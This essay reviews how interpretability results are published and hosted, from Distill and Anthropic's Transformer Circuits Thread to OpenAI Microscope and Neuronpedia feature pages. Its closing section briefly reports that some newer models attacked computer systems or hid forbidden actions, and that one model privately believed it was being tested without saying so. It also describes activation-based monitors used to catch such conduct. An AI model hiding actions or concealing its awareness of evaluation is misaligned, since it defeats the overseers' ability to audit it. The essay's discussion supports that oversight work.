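Anyone can download InceptionV1, so a reader who doubted an entry in Distill's catalogues could test it on new images. Readers of the Thread can't download Claude. They can explore the graphs that Lindsey and colleagues published, but they can't make graphs for their own prompts, so they can't check whether the method succeeds a quarter of the time.

Anthropic has replied mainly by releasing tools for other models. In 2025 it published code for making attribution graphs on open models and a website for exploring the graphs. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from another company, Goodfire, tested the method on a mechanism that researchers already understood. Gurnee and colleagues released their code and prompts, and Neuronpedia hosts a version of their lens for open models.

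The lens is also easy to rebuild. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts work almost as well as a thousand, and Nanda found that a coding agent could build the lens fairly well from the paper. When Nanda's team tried it on a model with 397 billion parameters, four prompts took about an hour on eight high-end chips.

These replies work for the methods but only partly for the findings. When Nanda's poetry test failed on Qwen, the cause could have been a mistake in the replication, a difference between the models, or an error in the original. An outsider can fix the first and investigate the second, but only someone with access to Claude can rule out an error in the original. A catalogue of a closed model's features has the same limitation, because other researchers can read the entries but can't test them on new text unless the company lets them.

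However, few outsiders could have studied Claude. If Anthropic's team had studied only open models, readers could have checked everything, but they would have learned less about the systems people use.

Anthropic also decides what to leave out of the Thread. Ameisen said the team had discussed whether its articles might end up in training data and show future models how researchers inspect them. So far the team has preferred to publish, because it wants more people to work on the problem. That policy is reasonable, but readers can't tell what has been left out. Kent Anderson complained that most of Distill's authors worked at Google, and the Thread is worse on that measure, since the 2025 article lists Anthropic as the only affiliation. Readers are unlikely to mistake the Thread for an independent journal, although the article's ready-made citation lists "Transformer Circuits Thread" as the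 journal.

### Smaller heirs

Distill's template is the easiest part of the journal to reuse, and Ha's sites use it. The template gives an article the look of Distill without the journal's editing or review, so the familiar layout is not a sign of quality.

The ICLR blogposts track restores some of the reviewing. Authors submit posts, usually about published research, and the conference's reviewers help decide which to accept. Explaining existing research in this way is close to the role that Olah and Carter wanted for distillers. The track is better suited to explaining what a catalogue contains than to publishing a new one.

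When Distill closed, its editors pointed authors to VISxAI, a workshop on visualization for explaining AI at the IEEE VIS conference. Because the workshop is for people who make interactive explanations, a submission's figures count as part of the contribution. The editors had also imagined a "Distill Arxiv" where anyone could post an interactive article as physicists post PDFs, but VISxAI doesn't provide that. Its yearly schedule is fine for an explanation but awkward for a catalogue that its makers expect to keep correcting.

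## Hosted interfaces: when the catalogue leaves the article

A hosted interface is a website backed by a database, where people can look up and inspect features without starting from an article. It suits a catalogue that needs frequent correction, because its makers can replace a label or add a model without reissuing the whole catalogue. People come to it with a question, such as what unit 447 responds to or whether a model has a feature for sarcasm, and decide what to look at first without an author to guide them.

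### OpenAI Microscope

In April 2020, a month after Distill opened its Circuits thread, OpenAI launched Microscope, a website with pictures of every neuron in the important layers of eight image-recognition networks (or nine, according to another paragraph of the announcement). Shan Carter was one of its three main contributors. Users could see feature visualizations, photographs that strongly activated a neuron, and plots of its response to families of artificial images (InfoQ, 2020). The collection contained millions of images, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models*.

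OpenAI explained the purpose with an example. A researcher claims that unit 447 of layer 4c in InceptionV1 is a car detector, built from a wheel detector (unit 373 of 4b) and a window detector (unit 237 of 4b). If all three have web addresses, everyone discussing the claim can open the pages and judge it. They can also be sure they mean the same neuron. Confusion over this was a problem when five versions of InceptionV1 were in use.

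Researchers could already make these pictures with free software, but looking at a neuron took minutes, and Microscope cut that to seconds. If, for example, the wait fell from three minutes to five seconds per neuron, somebody going through the 1,056 neurons in the inventory of early vision would wait about an hour and a half in total instead of 53 hours. OpenAI's researchers called this speed essential to their discovery of unexpected features such as high-low frequency detectors.

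OpenAI also wanted the site to last. It described the site's main value as providing "persistent, shared artefacts" for comparing these models over the long term, according to a passage from the website quoted in Analytics India Magazine. The announcement was still online in August 2026, with no notice of closure, but that doesn't show that the site itself still works. OpenAI never said how long it would keep the pages up.

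At least one smaller site now does the same for InceptionV1 alone. It pairs each neuron's optimized picture with the ten ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most, cropped to the part responsible. Like Microscope, it identifies neurons by layer and channel number, so a reader with a dead Microscope link could look up the same neuron there, provided both sites use the same version of the network. Cammarata links to a browsable version of the improved InceptionV1, but that network has different weights, so the old layer and channel numbers don't help readers find neurons in it.

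### What a feature page contains

Similar pages for language models followed in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues published a browser for the features of their very small model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The largest had 33,554,432 features, which they round to 34 million. Each feature has an address, and the article links to dozens of these addresses for further examples.

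A good feature page includes examples from several levels of activation, because a feature can respond weakly to things that its strongest examples don't show. Feature 34M/31164353, for instance, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on mentions of the bridge, but its weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. Another feature, for transport infrastructure, responds strongly to trains, ferries and tunnels, and weakly to instructions about which holes to put mechanical parts through.

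Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand activations of each of four such features from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match with the description). Strong activations matched the descriptions well, and weak ones matched less well. Weak activation might be how the model being studied represents doubt, the autoencoder might have separated the features badly, or the description might be slightly wrong. A user can't tell from the page which of these explanations applies.

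A histogram next to the examples usually shows how often the feature activates at each strength. Readers can use it to judge whether the examples are typical. If nine in ten of a feature's activations are weak, the striking passages at the top of its page represent a small part of what it does. The page may also give the feature's density, which is the share of all words on which it is active at any strength.

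Another panel lists the output words that the feature makes more likely. The usual calculation gives each word w a score of

u_w · d,

where d is the feature's direction and u_w is the direction the model's last step uses to produce that word. A high score means that adding some of the feature to the final activations would raise the word's probability. For a feature in the middle of the network, the score is only a rough guide, because it ignores what the later layers do.

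The output words matter because some units are easier to understand from the text that follows an activation than from the text before it. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that appeared to have several unrelated functions. Often it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The automatic tool missed this because it used only the text before the activation.

The heading of the page is normally a short label that a language model writes after reading the examples. These labels often fail on new text, so the most useful part of the page may be the box where users can type in a sentence and see whether the feature responds. Neuronpedia, the main public site for looking up features, offers this test, which a printed page can't. The site has to run the model to do so, so the test is possible for open models but not for Claude.

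### A minute for each entry

At one minute per neuron, a person could look through the inventory of early vision in about 18 hours. The same pace is hopeless for the newer catalogues:

| Catalogue | Entries | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of early vision | 1,056 | 18 hours |
| Bricken and colleagues' largest autoencoder | 131,072 | 1.1 working years |
| Neurons with explanations on Neuronpedia | 8.6 million | 72 working years |
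| Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder | 34 million | 283 working years |
| The same, without features that never activate | about 12 million | 100 working years |

A working year here is 2,000 hours. The last row is much shorter because about 65% of the features in that autoencoder were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million words and word pieces. The neuron count comes from Neuronpedia's *Introduction* and covers ten models.

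Even the shorter figure rules out a guided tour like the one in the 2017 appendix. Templeton and colleagues said they had too many features to inspect and had not solved the problem of exploring them, so they relied on searching instead.

The researchers searched for features mainly by giving the model a relevant prompt and seeing which ones responded. On average, fewer than 300 features are active on a word, so checking a single word narrows 34 million entries by a factor of more than 100,000. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features were for that bridge, the word "bridge" in many languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks.

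The most active features often concern punctuation or grammar, so the researchers also used several prompts at once and kept only the features that responded to all of them. Prompts on other subjects helped remove the remaining unrelated features. When they searched with a photograph of the bridge, for example, they discarded every feature that also responded to a photograph of Taylor Swift. The features left included the bridge feature and two for San Francisco.

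The order of the results makes a big difference. Templeton and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. It needed California to reach the answer, Sacramento, but the California feature was only the 97th most active on the prompt, and the feature for the Los Angeles Lakers was 70th. They got a better ranking by estimating each feature's effect on the answer:

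attribution of feature i = fᵢ (g · dᵢ).

Here fᵢ is the feature's activity, dᵢ is its direction, and g measures how the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" changes with each activation. The labels in the activation atlas come from nearly the same calculation. As a check, the researchers switched off each active feature in turn to find the ten with the largest effect. The ten features with the highest attribution included eight of these, while the ten most active features included only three. The researchers admitted that the example was somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the method found nothing interesting.

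Automatic labels make all of these searches faster, since a user can scan a list of phrases instead of reading examples for each result. Neuronpedia lets users search more than 50 million features and other directions by the meaning of their labels or by running their own text through a model. Programs can also do some of the grouping that Olah's team did by hand. In a 2023 project at OpenAI, GPT-4 labelled the neurons of an older model, GPT-2. The researchers then sorted the labels into clusters by meaning and had GPT-4 name each cluster, according to a passage Willison quotes in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. But Cammarata, who started the project, recalls that only about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable even on its most generous measure, so most of the clusters must have been full of labels that didn't explain much.

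A search of a hosted catalogue that finds nothing is harder to interpret than an article without the right picture. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. A borough without a known feature might have one under an unhelpful label, the model might represent it by a combination of broader features, or the autoencoder might be too small.

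They did find a rule of thumb for the last case. A concept has about an even chance of having its own feature if its frequency in the training text is slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, a name that appears once in five million words probably has its own feature, and one that appears once in a hundred million probably doesn't. A user who knows this can at least judge whether a result was likely.

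### Citing an entry in a database

People cite, date and credit a journal article as a whole. When a catalogue has its own website, researchers also need to cite single entries, which are less fixed than articles.

A feature's name isn't enough to identify it. In Templeton and colleagues' smallest autoencoder, one feature represents San Francisco. The middle one has two features in its place, and the largest has eleven, for more specific aspects of the city. Saying that Claude has "a San Francisco feature" is therefore accurate for the smallest autoencoder but misleading for the larger two. An address such as 34M/31164353 avoids this problem by specifying both the autoencoder and the feature's position in it. Neuronpedia extends this to many models. *Announcing Neuronpedia*, its launch post, describes direct links to any autoencoder, layer, feature or list of features.

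A link like this identifies the feature, but what the page says about it can change. A better model may write a new label, or the site may choose its examples from a different collection of text, which can change the apparent meaning considerably. Anyone who cites an entry would be wise to copy the label and a few of the examples, with the date. In May 2026, a PDF version of Templeton and colleagues' article appeared on arXiv, which in effect provides such a copy. In it, they still tell readers to click on a feature's number for more examples. As with the PDF of *Zoom In*, the links could stop working, but the examples in the text would survive.

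Credit is complicated too, because one person may train the autoencoder, another person or a language model may write the label, and someone else may run the website. Neuronpedia lists each release under the names of the researchers or companies that made it, so the people who trained the autoencoders usually get credit, though two releases were still credited to "Under Peer Review" in October 2026. The site's suggested citation for itself lists only its founder, Johnny Lin, as author.

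People who write labels get less credit for their work. Neuronpedia began as a game in which volunteers submitted more than 10,000 explanations of neurons. According to Neuronpedia, half of these scored higher than GPT-4's. The site closed the game in early 2024 to concentrate on tools for researchers. Ten thousand labels would cover only one in 5,000 of the entries it can now search, so people could never have labelled them all. Their labels might have been more useful on the few entries that other researchers rely on, where an error does the most damage. A journal could have given someone a publication for checking a few hundred of those entries.

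The links from articles to a hosted catalogue are the most fragile part. An old interactive article needs only a file server, and even then it may break. Neuronpedia holds more than five terabytes of data, has to run language models for its live tests, and depends on donations and grants, including some from Anthropic. Decode, the organization behind it, releases the code and data under the MIT licence, so another group could copy the whole site if the money ran out. But the copy would have a new address, and somebody would have to redirect or repair the links in every article that cites the original.

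Neuronpedia also hosts a viewer for the attribution graphs that people make with Anthropic's free code, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). No catalogue could list these graphs in advance, because each covers a single output and there are as many possible graphs as prompts. The site displays a graph of a Dallas example for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, so readers who can't run Claude can at least see how another model handles a similar question.

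Hosted interfaces let more people publish. A team put a great deal of work into checking and drawing the case studies in Anthropic's *Biology* article, whereas anyone can generate a graph and send a colleague the link. Such a link is in effect a small, unreviewed publication, and it looks the same whether its maker spent a minute or a week on it.

### Finding a way without an author

When Microscope opened, the blogger Stephen Downes wrote in *OpenAI Microscope* that it would be "pretty easy to get lost browsing this." A tidier menu would not have helped much, because readers also need an author to tell them which entries matter and where the evidence is weak. Someone who reaches a unit in layer 4e through a search or a link, for example, has probably never seen the 2017 appendix's warning about the later layers.

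Researchers have also written articles that link to a database of features. OpenAI's description of a car detector does this in a single sentence with three links, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* does it at length. Readers can follow the paper's argument from the few examples printed under each feature, open the feature's page if they doubt the description, or explore an interactive map of its neighbours. The paper leaves out the link for one harm-related feature because its examples were so unpleasant.

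By 2026 the article could be very short. In October Anthropic published a note on the J++ lens, an improved version of the Jacobian lens. The original lens gave every position in a text equal weight, although some positions added mostly noise. The new version groups the activations into clusters and calculates a separate lens for each. It then combines these lenses using learned weights, which mostly drop the clusters that give poor results. The note explains this in two paragraphs and links to a full post on LessWrong, code on GitHub, the finished lenses on Hugging Face and a saved demonstration on Neuronpedia.

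This modest result is spread across five websites. Each site does its part well, and the researchers didn't have to build their own interactive figure. But five organizations have to keep their pages running for the result to stay complete, whereas Distill kept an article and its figures together. The new lens is also a direct replacement for the old one and can give different words for the same activations, so a reader who follows the link in a few years will need to know which lens produced the page.

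Authors can embed Neuronpedia's pages in an article, which gives them something close to a Distill figure with little effort. But someone else can change an embedded page after publication. If it shows new examples or a new label, the reader no longer sees the evidence the author described. Authors can guard against this by printing the evidence their argument depends on and using the database for everything else. They need to print that evidence anyway, because many readers never click.

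### Does anyone still want the full catalogue?

The long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. On 3 December 2026, the team announced that it was now concentrating on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Meanwhile, newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some have attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out what a model was representing when it did these things.

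Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. Two of the best-known groups in the field have now stopped treating a complete decomposition as their main goal.

Researchers already had good reason to doubt that anyone could finish a full catalogue of features. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than existed in just one layer of one model. They thought that finding all the features in every layer with their methods would take far more computing power than training the model had. They also had no way of knowing when they had found them all.

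An investigator looking into one incident doesn't need all those entries. A description of the activations at the moment in question may be enough. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce one by training two copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards a close match, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped its auditors find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

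Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating activations into text, though they aren't reliable enough to be the main line of defence. These tools need no dictionary of features, so they don't produce a catalogue to browse. Each description applies to a single activation, so another researcher can't look it up by number and compare it with its neighbours. Neuronpedia now displays these tools, including the Jacobian lens, prominently on its home page, so a hosted interface can evidently outlast the kind of catalogue it was built for.

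A complete catalogue may still be possible for neurons, because a network has a fixed number of them. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job in each direction (positive or negative) and that 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures are rough and depend on what counts as one job.

A catalogue like this can be useful to people who never read it through. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a simple similarity search or an AI agent to choose neurons for safety work, based on the passages that activated them most strongly, their automatic descriptions and their lens readings. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

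The limit of a minute per entry applies to people. If an agent took one second per entry, a hundred copies of it could review all 8.6 million neurons on Neuronpedia in about a day, but someone would then have to interpret their notes.
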